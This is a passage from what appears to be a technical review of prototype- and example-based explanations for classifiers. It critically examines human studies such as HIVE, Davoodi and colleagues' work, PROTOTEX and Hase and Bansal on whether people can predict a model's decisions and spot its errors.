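The researchers used two sets of images, one of 200 photographs of butterflies and moths and one of 3,166 chest X-rays that were normal or showed pneumonia. An ordinary network learned to classify the images in each set with more than 97% accuracy. The researchers trained a second network on human similarity judgments as well as on the labels. To collect the judgments, they showed people a reference image and two others and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. Eighty people gave 4,000 answers about the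 butterflies and moths, and 100 people gave 2,000 about the X-rays.

For each answer, the second network's training objective included the penalty

max(d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, other) + 1, 0)

where d is the distance in latent space. The penalty is 0 only if the image that the person chose is closer to the reference by at least 1. If the distances are 2 and 2.5, for example, the penalty is 0.5. This term had the same weight as the usual classification loss, so one latent space had to serve both purposes.

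New participants then classified test images using one labeled example from each class. None of them saw the network's prediction, and those who classified the X-rays had no medical training. For butterflies and moths, each group had 30 participants.

| Examples shown | Correct on butterflies and moths | Correct on X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random example from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary network's nearest from each class | 60.5% | 63.8% |
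| Human-trained network's nearest from each class | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary network's neighbors reduced accuracy on butterflies and moths by 17 percentage points compared with random examples. On X-rays they were no better than random examples, and the small difference could be due to chance. Neighbors from the network trained on human judgments were much more helpful in both tasks.

A likely reason for the harm is that the moth closest to a butterfly in latent space is relatively hard for the network to tell from butterflies, and it may look like a butterfly to people too. That wouldn't matter if the nearest butterfly looked even more similar, but nothing ensured that the ordinary network's nearest butterfly would look similar. Another condition supports this explanation. Participants still saw the ordinary network's nearest example from the class it predicted, but they saw its *farthest*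 example from the other class instead of its nearest, and their accuracy on butterflies and moths rose from 60.5% to 79.5%.

A direct comparison of neighbors gave a much smaller difference. Participants saw an image and two neighbors from the same class, one from each network, and picked the neighbor that looked more similar to the image. They preferred the human-trained network's neighbor 53.2% of the time for butterflies and moths. For X-rays the figure was 51.6%, which is not reliably different from 50%. But choosing a label requires judging whether an image looks more like the butterfly or the moth, and comparing two butterflies doesn't measure that.

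All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the true label. Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the network's output. For butterflies and moths, this hardly affects the scores, because the network classified 97.5% of the images correctly. But the test set had only about 40 images, so the network made roughly one error, which is far too few to show whether people could tell when it would be wrong.

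### Faithful neighbors and persuasive ones

Suppose one network classifies an X-ray, and a second network, trained only to imitate human judgments of similarity, picks a similar-looking X-ray to explain the decision. The example may be convincing, but the first network never used that similarity. Liu and colleagues call this persuasion rather than justification. A faithful example is close to the input in the classifier's own latent space, so they trained a single network for both purposes.

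A neighbor can be faithful without being a reason for the decision. The networks in their experiments were ordinary classifiers, so deleting the nearest X-ray from the collection after training would change the explanation but not the label. In a nearest-neighbor classifier, deleting it could also change the label.

The choice of examples can also persuade people to accept the classifier's label. One condition paired the nearest example from the predicted class with the farthest from the other class. Distances were measured in the classifier's own latent space, but the pairing made the predicted label look better than the alternative. With the human-trained network, people in this condition reached 97.8% accuracy on butterflies and moths and 90.0% on X-rays, the best results in the study. They did well because the network was nearly always right. If it mistook a butterfly for a moth, they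 would see the most similar moth beside the least similar butterfly and would probably repeat the mistake. Liu and colleagues used this arrangement only to test the features, and they warn against using it in practice.

A faithful neighbor that looks wrong can be useful to an overseer because it suggests that the network is relying on something other than what people see. Replacing it with a better-looking example would remove that warning. A faithful neighbor can also look right even though the network chose it for a different reason than a person would, as happened with the compressed birds.

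### Remedies

Training on human judgments has the best evidence among the remedies, but how well it works depends on whether people notice features related to the labels. Liu and colleagues tested this with drawings of fictional insects and a program that stood in for a person. Head and body size determined the species, while tail length and texture were irrelevant. When the program weighed all four features equally in judging similarity, it classified every insect correctly using neighbors from a network trained on its judgments, compared with 92.9% using neighbors from an ordinary network. When it judged only by tail length and texture, the figures were 75.9% and 75.3%. An untrained person may rely more on irrelevant features when comparing X-rays than a radiologist would.

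The simulations also suggest that the benefit comes from human perception and not from extra information about the labels. In a version where ordinary neighbors gave 89.7% accuracy, training on comparisons between two insects of the same species raised accuracy to 96.0%, although such comparisons contain no information about which species an insect belongs to. Training on artificial judgments based only on the labels lowered accuracy to 72.3%.

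Collecting human judgments takes a lot of work. *AlignFace* (2026), which presents a measure of how similar faces look, recruited 78 people to compare faces overall and 611 to compare them on 20 separate attributes. It kept 8,880 ratings of overall similarity and 72,450 of attributes. It also dropped trials, including those on which people were closely divided, with between 30% and 70% choosing the same face. This gives the network a clearer target but leaves out the comparisons that have no agreed human answer.

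Kim and Ha tried to retrieve cases that look more like the input without collecting human judgments. Their network compares whole images with 2,000 stored training images and learns to reconstruct its input as well as classify it. In the test with withheld labels, its top case had the right narrow label 39.9% of the time, about twice ProtoPFormer's rate. It also scored better on automatic measures of visual similarity, but no people took part in the evaluation. One training term, which controls how many stored images the network relies on for each input, made the retrieved images slightly more similar to the input but lowered accuracy on photographs of ten everyday categories from 97.4% to 96.7%.

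Another approach is to explain the network's similarity scores to people without changing how they are computed. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) edited the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of photographs and measured how much each edit lowered ProtoPNet's similarity score. If a match scores 4 before the edits, 3.9 after its hue is changed and 2.5 after its texture is blurred, then hue has an importance of 0.1 and texture 1.5. Averaging these importances over the training photographs, with more weight on those that match the prototype well, gives a description of the prototype that people can read before they see any new input.

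Some of the descriptions contradict what a person would guess. For one learned prototype, which shows red webbed feet, hue mattered far more than shape. The birds from other species that matched it best had red feet without webbing, though a viewer might expect it to match other webbed feet. Another prototype shows a red eye but mainly responds to the light and dark stripes around it, so it also matches birds with black eyes. Someone would need these corrections to predict the network's matches. Nauta and colleagues argue that the corrections make the network easier to simulate, but they did not test this on users. Their method also covers only the five properties they chose to edit, so an overseer could miss a clue outside those five, such as compression.

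A single learned prototype or part detector may also respond to two unrelated things, such as heads and wings. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) let users split such detectors in PIP-Net. A program finds detectors whose best-matching patches fall into two dissimilar groups. The user sorts these patches into two concepts. The system then copies the detector and trains each copy on one concept, keeping the network's other features fixed.

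The researchers tested this on birds, cars and pets, with 18 people for each and the ten detectors that the program ranked as most inconsistent. Participants agreed that these detectors were inconsistent in 71% of cases for pets and up to 92% for birds. After the split, they rated 80% to 88% as more consistent. The task took six to ten minutes on average. When the program did the sorting itself on the bird photographs, the share of a detector's patches that showed its most common body part rose from 84% to 90%, and the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

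The ratings are weaker evidence than this measurement because the raters had just done the splitting themselves and may have expected an improvement. Participants agreed with one another on only 50% of their sorting decisions for pets, compared with 89% for birds, so a network split to suit one person may not suit another. The study did not test whether splitting a detector helped people predict which patches it would match next.

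### Which kinds of agreement go with understanding

Human similarity judgments range from broad ones, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, to fine ones, such as how alike two species of butterfly look. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether a network's agreement with people on broad judgments or on fine ones goes with features that people can understand. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activity of six image networks down into thousands of separate features. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant regions marked, and an artificial image that also activated it. They clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. In other trials, they described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

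The typical score for clicks ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for the larger of two networks trained on labels, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Networks that agreed more with people about broad similarity tended to have features that were easier to locate. The rank correlation was 0.84 on one set of human judgments, which was statistically significant, and 0.71 on another, which was not. For fine similarity, the correlations were −0.41 and 0.20, and neither was significant.

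With only six networks, these correlations can't establish what makes a feature understandable. They also don't contradict Liu and colleagues, who improved people's accuracy by training on fine comparisons between insects. Colin and colleagues note that networks tend to agree with people about fine similarity to much the same degree, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures. The tasks also differ, since people locate a feature in one and decide which of two neighbors looks closer in the other. The network trained on labels was the worst at predicting odd-one-out choices in Born and colleagues' data, yet here people were best at locating the features of the larger label-trained network.

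The strongest correlation, 0.91, was with how narrowly a feature's activity concentrates in one part of the image. A feature that is active over half a photograph gives people little idea of what it responds to. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) imposes more structure on DINOv2 by assigning each small region of an image to exactly one of 1,024 learned parts, with at most 16 parts per image. A separate code records how a part looks in that image, such as which type of wheel it is. Accuracy on a large set of everyday photographs was 83.2%, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2 itself. In both automatic measures and a user study, these parts were more consistent from image to image than those of a network that learned its concepts with the help of language.

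People can't always tell when they have misunderstood a feature. In Colin and colleagues' study, participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, which were the hardest to locate.

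## Working out a decision from its explanation

People can predict a network's decision most easily when they see its explanation of the same photograph. If the explanation includes the scores, they only have to add them up. Otherwise, they also have to judge how strong each match is. Of the two main studies of part-prototype networks, only one showed people the scores, and the results of the two studies differ widely.

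### Judging the matches by eye

Kim and colleagues ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree as part of *HIVE*, a set of 19 studies with 950 online participants, 50 in each. Most participants knew little about machine learning. In the studies of the two prototype networks, participants saw photographs of birds from the usual 200 species without the species names, so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds.

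In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was right. Half of the ten predictions were wrong.

| | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped people a little in telling right predictions from wrong ones. The version Kim and colleagues used was right on about 80% of test photographs. If people believed its predictions at the same rates in ordinary use as in the study, then out of 1,000 predictions they would doubt 93 wrong ones and 214 right ones, and accept the other 107 wrong ones. With ProtoTree, people could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones. They had little trouble with decision trees in general, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly.

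The distinction task is closer to predicting a decision. Participants saw four ProtoPNet explanations of one photograph, one for each of the four highest-scoring species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the correct species. According to its supplementary material, *HIVE* used only photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, so the correct species was also always the network's choice. *HIVE* also removed the scores, class weights and heat maps, and shuffled the prototypes. Participants were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

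For ProtoTree, participants followed the tree's path down to its last two tests, then judged for themselves whether each part was present. Two yes-or-no answers give four possible outcomes, and participants reached the right one 33.8% of the time. If they did equally well on both tests and their errors were independent, they answered about 58% of individual tests correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

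Participants seem to have understood ProtoPNet's procedure. On a four-point similarity scale, they gave an average rating of 2.9 to the matches for the species they chose and 2.1 to those for the species they rejected. Like the network, they chose the species whose prototypes looked most like the photograph, but they judged similarity themselves. Their ratings had no reliable correlation with ProtoPNet's scores, and for ProtoTree the correlation was 0.06. Participants' and networks' similarity judgments must still agree to some extent, because participants did much better than chance. The correlation for ProtoPNet may understate the agreement, because it combines matches from different photographs, and the network's scores are not comparable across photographs.

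Adding up evidence by eye is also hard in itself. *HIVE* included BagNet, a network that makes a heat map for each class and predicts the class whose map has the largest total. Participants saw four of these maps and only had to pick the one with the most red. On bird photographs, they identified the network's choice 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, while guessing would give 25%. Kim and colleagues did not run this test on wrong predictions by ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, so *HIVE* does not show how well people can work out those predictions from the networks' explanations.

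Participants valued the explanations anyway. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars. They rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the tasks, and at 3.5 after seeing how well they did.

### Adding up visible scores

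Davoodi and colleagues object that *HIVE* covers only two part-prototype networks and one set of photographs, and that people may differ in what they mean by a rating such as "somewhat similar". The objection about ratings applies to their correlations with the network's scores, but not to the distinction task, in which people chose an explanation.

They also object that *HIVE* measures people against the true species, although nobody knows whether the participants could tell 200 species apart. This is a fair criticism of the agreement task. When ProtoPNet makes a mistake, it has found strong matches with the wrong species, so a person who follows the explanation perfectly may well accept the wrong answer. The criticism doesn't apply to ProtoPNet's distinction task, because there the true species and the network's choice were the same.

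Their most important objection is to the hidden scores, so they showed the scores in their own experiment. Participants saw a photograph of a bird, a car or an animal such as a cat or wolf, along with the network's ten strongest matches in order of strength. Each match came with a score, measured relative to 100% for the strongest match, and a number that stood for its class. Participants then gave the number of the class they thought the network had chosen. The experiment used 607 of these explanations, from five networks.

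| Network | Participants named the network's choice |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 48.8% |

Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position, and SPARROW trains its prototypes to be more distinct from one another.

These results are much better than *HIVE*'s, but participants could have achieved them without looking at the pictures. Suppose the ten matches for one photograph have these class numbers and scores.

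| Class number | Relative scores (%) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100, 84, 80, 71, 66, 60 | 461 |
| 42 | 90, 58 | 148 |
| 105 | 62, 57 | 119 |

Class 17 has the strongest match, the most matches and the highest total, so a participant would give the same answer without seeing the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues encouraged participants to answer this way by telling them to look at the class numbers and explaining that the network bases its decision on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are.

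The 96% for ProtoPNet therefore shows that people can add up evidence given as numbers, so ProtoPNet's last step is simple enough for them to follow. It doesn't show that they could have found the matches or estimated the scores themselves, and in the same researchers' similarity experiment people accepted only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches. Comparing participants with a simple rule, such as always naming the most frequent class number, would show whether they contributed anything beyond counting.

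ProtoPool's result shows that even this last step can be too hard. Its classes share prototypes, so participants saw three class numbers beside each match instead of one. If a match listed classes 17, 42 and 105, participants could not tell from its relative score which of the three it supported most.

### What ten matches leave out

Davoodi and colleagues tested people only on photographs for which the network's ten strongest prototypes led to the same decision as the full set. Without this filter, some lists of ten would have favored a class the network didn't choose. An overseer doesn't have this filter and will sometimes see these misleading short explanations.

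ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet reached most of their decisions about birds with ten prototypes, but ProtoPool made the same decision with ten as with all 202 for only 12% of bird photographs. Even with 100, it did so for only 39%. Its 48.8% result in the prediction test therefore excludes most of its decisions about birds.

The earlier example of one close match against three fair ones shows how a short list of matches can mislead. Class A had scores of 2.40, 0.22 and 0.22, and class B had three scores of 0.98. The network chose B. The table shows which class a person would name if they added up only the strongest matches.

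| Matches shown | Total for A | Total for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.40 | 1.96 | A |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.94 | B |
| 5 | 2.62 | 2.94 | B |
| All 6 | 2.84 | 2.94 | B |

A person shown three of the six matches gives the wrong answer. With four, the person gives the right answer but can't be certain of it, because A's two hidden scores could each be as high as 0.98, the lowest score shown. With five, the remaining score can't be higher than 0.22, so A's total can't exceed 2.84 and the answer must be B.

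*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) defines explanations to meet this requirement. An explanation is a condition on an input's features in latent space, and the network must give the same label to every input that meets the condition. The explanation is minimal if removing any part of it would break this guarantee. *Beyond L₂* extends the method to newer prototype networks. A guaranteed explanation can't mislead the way the list of three matches does, but it may be too long to use. For most of ProtoPool's decisions about birds, a guarantee based on the strongest matches would need more than 100 of them.

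Training a network with fewer prototypes makes complete explanations shorter, but it can make the matches worse. Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet to distinguish seven kinds of animals with only seven prototypes. It was still right about 88% of the time, but its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. The network can classify a photograph correctly even if the photograph is far from the right prototype, as long as it is farther from the other six.

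### What the highlighted regions show

People who judge matches by eye also depend on the regions that the explanation highlights. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, point out that this highlighting is the only part of the explanation that may be unfaithful to the network. The scores and class weights come directly from the network's calculation, but the highlighting requires an extra step.

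Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, criticize how ProtoPNet makes a heat map and box for a prototype. The software stretches the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph, smooths the values in between, and draws the smallest box that contains the top 5% of the values. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 49 scores has to cover about 1,000 pixels, so the smooth heat map looks far more precise than the information behind it.

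The method also assumes that a patch describes only the matching position in the photograph. But a patch's vector comes from many layers of calculation, and each layer brings in information from a wider area. In most of the networks used for ProtoPNet and its successors, every patch depends on the whole photograph. Even in the network whose patches depend on the smallest area, that area averages about 70% of the photograph. A box around a woodpecker's head may therefore not show that the bark beside it also affected the score.

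A pixel can affect a score without affecting it much. Nauta and Seifert review experiments in which researchers removed the pixels that seemed most relevant to a match, a few at a time. The similarity score fell, as it should if the pictures are roughly right. It fell faster when the researchers chose the pixels with a newer method that traces the score back through the network. So the original pictures are informative, but they locate the evidence less accurately than the newer method does.

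The boxes can also mislead people. Davoodi and colleagues give an example in which the network responded to areas of background, but the box also included part of the subject, so a person would naturally assume that the subject produced the match. In their experiments, they instead outlined the areas where the heat map exceeded 70%, which avoids this problem but still relies on the stretched grid.

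They list the boxes among *HIVE*'s flaws, and the boxes, rather than different ideas of similarity, may cause some of the disagreement between people's ratings and the networks' scores. PixPNet, a network designed by Carmichael and colleagues, could help separate these causes. It limits how much of the photograph each patch can depend on and highlights exactly that area, and its accuracy is competitive with that of similar networks.

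### Newer studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 also ask people to choose between options, but the options differ so much that the scores are not comparable.

| Method | What participants had to identify | Chance | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet in *HIVE*, birds | The correct species, from explanations for the top four | 25% | 54.5% |
| EPIC, everyday photographs | The network's choice, from explanations for the top two classes | 50% | 56.8% |
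| EPIC, birds | The same | 50% | 55.0% |
| ProDG, everyday photographs | The favored class's explanation, when the alternative came from a random class | 50% | 73% |
| DisParQ, birds, cars and other images | The region that matches a learned part | 25% or less | 69% |

EPIC and ProDG explain ordinary networks that are already trained. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2025) rearranges a network's features so that each responds to as few things as possible, then illustrates each feature with the training images that activate it most. This doesn't change the network's decisions, and the network never compares a new photograph with these images. The studies are still relevant because people see the same kind of explanation that a prototype network gives.

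In EPIC's prediction test, 60 people per set of photographs saw explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes and guessed which one it had chosen. They did only slightly better than chance. The test is hard because these are the two classes the network came closest to confusing, but an overseer often faces the same difficulty when a decision is close.

Borycki and colleagues also list results for other networks on birds, including 51.5% for ProtoPNet, which is not reliably above chance, and 60.0% for PIP-Net. These figures probably come from earlier studies with other participants, so small differences between networks mean little. ProtoPNet's 51.5% is compatible with *HIVE*'s 54.5%, even though *HIVE*'s task had four options. Someone who could always rule out two of the four species and then guessed between the others would score 50% on that task.

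The same researchers repeated *HIVE*'s agreement task with EPIC's explanations. For everyday photographs, people believed 63.7% of the right predictions and 55.3% of the wrong ones, but for birds they believed wrong predictions more often (70.6%) than right ones (61.1%).

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates features with pictures from an image generator, so it needs no access to the training data. The paper compares its participants' score of 73% on everyday photographs with 57% for EPIC's participants, but ProDG's participants had an easier task. One of the two explanations they saw came from a randomly selected class, whereas EPIC's participants had to reject the network's second choice. ProDG's participants did worse on birds than on everyday photographs; in the bird test, the randomly selected class was always another bird.

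The most informative new test covers DisParQ, the network that assigns each image region to one learned part, although participants didn't have to predict a class. Pardyl and colleagues showed 120 people example patches of a learned part and a new image with four marked regions. Participants were asked to choose the region where the network had located that part, or to answer "none of the above". They were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 52% for CFM, which used language to help learn its parts. On birds alone, DisParQ and PIP-Net were nearly equal, at 65% and 64%.

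This test required participants to find the match, a step that Davoodi and colleagues' participants could skip. But the model had located some part in each of the four regions, so participants did not have to predict whether it would find the part at all, or how much the part would count toward the decision. Errors in finding the match also add up over a whole explanation. Pardyl and colleagues explain a DisParQ decision with its four most important parts. If a person locates each part correctly 69% of the time and the errors are independent, all four will be correct only 23% of the time.

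## Predicting decisions that have not been explained

Participants in Davoodi and colleagues' study named ProtoPNet's choice 96% of the time, but they could see its scores for each photograph. An overseer who wants to anticipate a failure doesn't have those scores and must extrapolate from earlier decisions. Few experiments on case-based models test whether people can do this, and the one with the strictest controls used movie reviews and income records instead of photographs.

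### A prototype model for reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation on two tasks. In one task, a classifier labeled sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. In the other, it used personal records to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One kind of explanation came from a prototype model that the researchers adapted from ProtoPNet. Its score for a class is

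score = exp(−d²)

where d is the distance in latent space between the input and the class's closest learned prototype. The model compares whole reviews or records, and each class's other prototypes don't affect the score. It therefore always gives the label of the single closest prototype, and three fair matches can never outweigh a close one. In principle, this makes it easier to predict than ProtoPNet. It had 40 learned prototypes per class for the reviews and 20 per class for the incomes, and it was right about 81% and 82% of the time.

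Each explanation consisted of the score, the closest prototype, and up to six words or attributes that contributed most to the match. The researchers measured a word's contribution by removing the word and recording how much the similarity to that prototype changed.

The experiment had four controls, three of which came up earlier. Participants made predictions before and after seeing explanations, they saw no explanation of the input they were predicting, and the data were balanced so that guessing their own answer or "no change" would not help. The fourth control was that participants had to make a prediction for every input. If they could skip inputs, an explanation that applied to only a few inputs would look better than it was.

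Thirty-two students took part, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with a different task and explanation, and the analysis covers 2,166 answers from 39 tests. Each of the ten combinations of task and explanation had only about four tests. The table combines the two tasks.

| | Average accuracy before any explanations | Change with prototype explanations | 95% interval for the change |
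|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | 69.7% | −2.6 points | −12.2 to +7.0 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 63.1% | +9.5 points | +1.0 to +18.1 |

The interval for the forward result includes both a loss of 12 points and a worthwhile gain of 6, so the result doesn't show that prototype explanations are useless for predicting new decisions. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many answers.

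The counterfactual result (p = .032) was the only statistically significant gain among ten combinations of explanation and test type. If none of the explanations had an effect and the ten results were independent, at least one p-value this low would occur about 28% of the time. Nauta and Seifert later cited the result as a finding that prototype models are effective in counterfactual tests, a stronger claim than these statistics justify.

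The 12.2-point difference between the two tests is also uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, its 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 25 points, so prototype explanations may help equally in both tests, by a few points.

Participants averaged almost 70% on the forward test before they saw any explanations. That is well above the 50% expected if they had predicted that the model would give the same answer they would, and their errors were unrelated to the model's. They therefore either learned something from the 16 unexplained examples or tended to make the same mistakes as the model.

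### Why counterfactual prediction might be easier

If the difference is real, memory could be one reason for it. In the forward test, participants had to predict without looking back at the 16 explained examples, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. In the counterfactual test, they could see the explanation next to the original input and the edited one. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototype explanations may help only when people see them side by side with inputs.

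The number of prototypes is another possible reason. Each explanation shows one prototype, so 16 explained reviews can show a participant at most 16 of the model's 80 prototypes. A new review may be closest to a prototype that the participant has never seen, and remembering every explanation perfectly would not help. The problem would be much worse for ProtoPNet, which has 2,000 prototypes for birds.

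Counterfactual prediction also requires less knowledge of the model. A participant only has to judge whether the edit removed what produced the original match. One review said that a film "pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model labeled it positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept the funny moment. The prototype explanation marked "but" and "funny" as important, and both words were still there, which correctly suggested that the label would stay the same. With this explanation or one from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word counted toward the label, five of six answers were right, compared with three of six before the explanation.

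This works only if the explanation identifies what mattered. Changing several words in another review, which praised a "bittersweet" film, switched the model's prediction from positive to negative. The prototype explanation showed a favorable review of a different film and marked no words as important, so participants had nothing to compare the edits with. Across all explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right, and no method improved on its earlier accuracy.

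Even if the gain in counterfactual prediction were certain, it would be of limited use to an overseer. Such predictions require a known decision on an almost identical input, but a radiologist's next scan usually comes from a different patient. The edited reviews were also often sentences that no reviewer would write.

### Neighbors of a baseball photograph

In the baseball study, Glasgow and colleagues tested more people (149) and told them the classifier's actual answer after each prediction, so they could learn from its mistakes. Most of the non-baseball photographs showed other sports.

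An image network reduced each photograph to 4,096 features, and a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, chose the label. The neighbors came from a two-dimensional map, but the forest did not use distances on that map. The experiment therefore tests whether similar cases help people predict a classifier, but it does not test whether people can predict one that decides by similarity.

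The table gives the average number of correct predictions in each block of 20 photographs.

| Block | Group without neighbors | Group with neighbors from block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

For a person who knows the true labels, each error foreseen adds a point to the baseline of 14 for always predicting that the classifier is right, and each false alarm takes one away:

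score = 14 + errors foreseen − false alarms

In the last block, the group with neighbors therefore had about 0.3 more correctly predicted errors than false alarms, while the other group had about 1.2 more false alarms than correctly predicted errors. These figures are approximate because participants themselves sometimes mislabeled the photographs.

A person who foresaw one of the six errors and raised 0.7 false alarms would score 14.3, and so would a person who foresaw five and raised 4.7. If missing an error is much worse than making an unnecessary check, the second person is far more useful to an overseer. Studies of this kind would be easier to apply if they reported both the number of errors foreseen and the number of false alarms.

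Participants appear to have treated the neighbors as votes. They gained most on photographs whose neighbors mostly matched the classifier's answer, and did worse than the other group when few neighbors matched it. The researchers deliberately chose photographs whose neighbors often belonged to the other class. Counting votes would predict a nearest-neighbor classifier perfectly if people saw the neighbors it used, but here it worked only when most neighbors on the map happened to match the forest's answer.

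People also labeled the photographs less accurately when they saw the neighbors. In the first block, the group that would later see neighbors labeled 98.9% correctly. With neighbors, its accuracy fell to 92.4% and then rose slightly to 93.4%, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, only 56% of people with neighbors gave the correct label, compared with 99% of those without.

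This is a serious problem for an overseer, who needs to know the right answer as well as the classifier's answer to recognize a mistake. In the last block, people who saw the neighbors mislabeled an average of about 1.3 of the 20 photographs, compared with about 0.4 for people who did not see them. Showing the neighbors only after the overseer has recorded a label might avoid the problem, but the experiment did not test this.

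Researchers can also choose examples that teach people how a classifier behaves. Yang and colleagues used Bayesian Teaching, which models how a person will revise their expectations after seeing an example, then picks examples that should bring those expectations closer to the classifier's actual behavior. These examples improved people's predictions of an image classifier. Whole images mainly helped people predict its correct answers in unfamiliar categories, while selected parts of images helped them detect its errors in familiar ones. People who guess that the classifier will give their own answer miss its errors most often in familiar categories, so the selected parts help where that strategy is weakest.

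### Examples for propaganda and sentiment

Tests of case-based text classifiers are closer to ProtoPNet in one respect, because the examples they show represent the prototypes behind the decision. Participants see examples selected for the sentence whose label they must predict, which makes the task easier than Hase and Bansal's forward test.

*PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that detects propaganda in news sentences. It measures the distances between a sentence and 20 learned prototypes, one of which represents the absence of propaganda, and bases its decision on a weighted sum of these distances. Because the prototypes are vectors with no text, the researchers represented each one by the closest training sentence.

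Participants predicted the classifier's labels for 20 sentences after being told that half of those labels were wrong. Before each prediction, they saw five training sentences, which represented either the prototypes that had influenced the decision most or a random selection. They could also answer that they had no idea, and the last column of the table leaves out those answers.

| | Correct | "No idea" | Correct among actual predictions |
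|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 43.3% | 23.3% | 56% |
| PROTOTEX's examples | 50% | 8% | 54% |
| PROTOTEX's examples, classifier right | 57% | 3.3% | 59% |
| PROTOTEX's examples, classifier wrong | 43% | 13.3% | 50% |

PROTOTEX's examples had an advantage over random ones because people who saw them were more willing to answer. When people made a prediction, they were right about as often with random examples as with PROTOTEX's. This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of PROTOTEX's examples, because people with random examples may have declined to answer on the hardest sentences. Still, it gives no evidence that PROTOTEX's examples taught people how the classifier decides.

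Das and colleagues compare the 50% with a guessing rate of 40%, the rate for choosing at random among five options, including "no idea". But someone who guessed at random and never chose "no idea" would be right 50% of the time. By that standard, people with PROTOTEX's examples did no better than guessing, either overall or in predicting the classifier's errors.

The examples influenced people's own judgments here too. In a separate task, participants decided for themselves whether sentences contained propaganda, and were right 59% of the time without help. On sentences the classifier had mislabeled, people who saw its examples were right only 38% of the time, and 26% when they also saw its prediction.

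*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) reports much higher scores for a similar design. Participants reproduced the classifier's decisions 90% of the time when it judged whether a review was positive, and 92% of the time when it judged whether a sentence answered a question. With random examples, the figures were 42.3% and 48.7%.

Participants could have achieved most of this result by guessing their own answer each time. The researchers used the best versions of the classifier, which were right about 97% of the time on reviews and 95% on questions. A person who labeled 93% of the reviews correctly, with errors independent of the classifier's, would match it 0.97 × 0.93 + 0.03 × 0.07 = 90.4% of the time without learning anything about it. Each participant saw 50 inputs per task, which would typically include one or two classifier errors on reviews and about three on questions, too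 few to show whether people could predict them.

Both tasks have two possible answers, so the scores below 50% with random examples suggest that those examples confused people. Part of the improvement with prototypes may be only that they didn't cause this confusion. With LIME's explanations, which contain no cases, people scored 87.3% and 90.3%, close to their scores with prototypes.

### Will the car drive safely?

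Prototypes can also explain programs that choose actions. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced prototype-wrapper networks for programs that learn to act by trial and error. Such a network keeps the trained program's features but chooses actions by comparing the current situation with prototypes that people select in advance. In a user study, it supported better-calibrated trust and better task performance than standard explanations or no explanation.

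In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) select the prototypes automatically. Each action, such as braking or turning left, has one prototype, a real situation from the program's experience. The network measures similarity with ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula.

One experiment tested the prototypes with a simulated racing car. Twenty-five people saw the prototypes, and another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups rated how likely the car was to drive safely in each of 20 scenes. Ten scenes came from the ordinary track, where the car drove safely. The other ten had new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them.

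The prototypes explained the car's general behavior, not its decision in a particular scene, so they couldn't reveal the answer. Participants could also consult them while making predictions, unlike the explanations in Hase and Bansal's forward test. Their position was much like that of an overseer who knows a system's stored cases and faces a new situation.

On the ordinary track, people with and without prototypes gave the car similar safety ratings. In the unfamiliar scenes, people without prototypes overestimated its safety, while those with prototypes were more accurate. The prototypes did not simply make people more suspicious, since that would have lowered their ratings on the ordinary track too.

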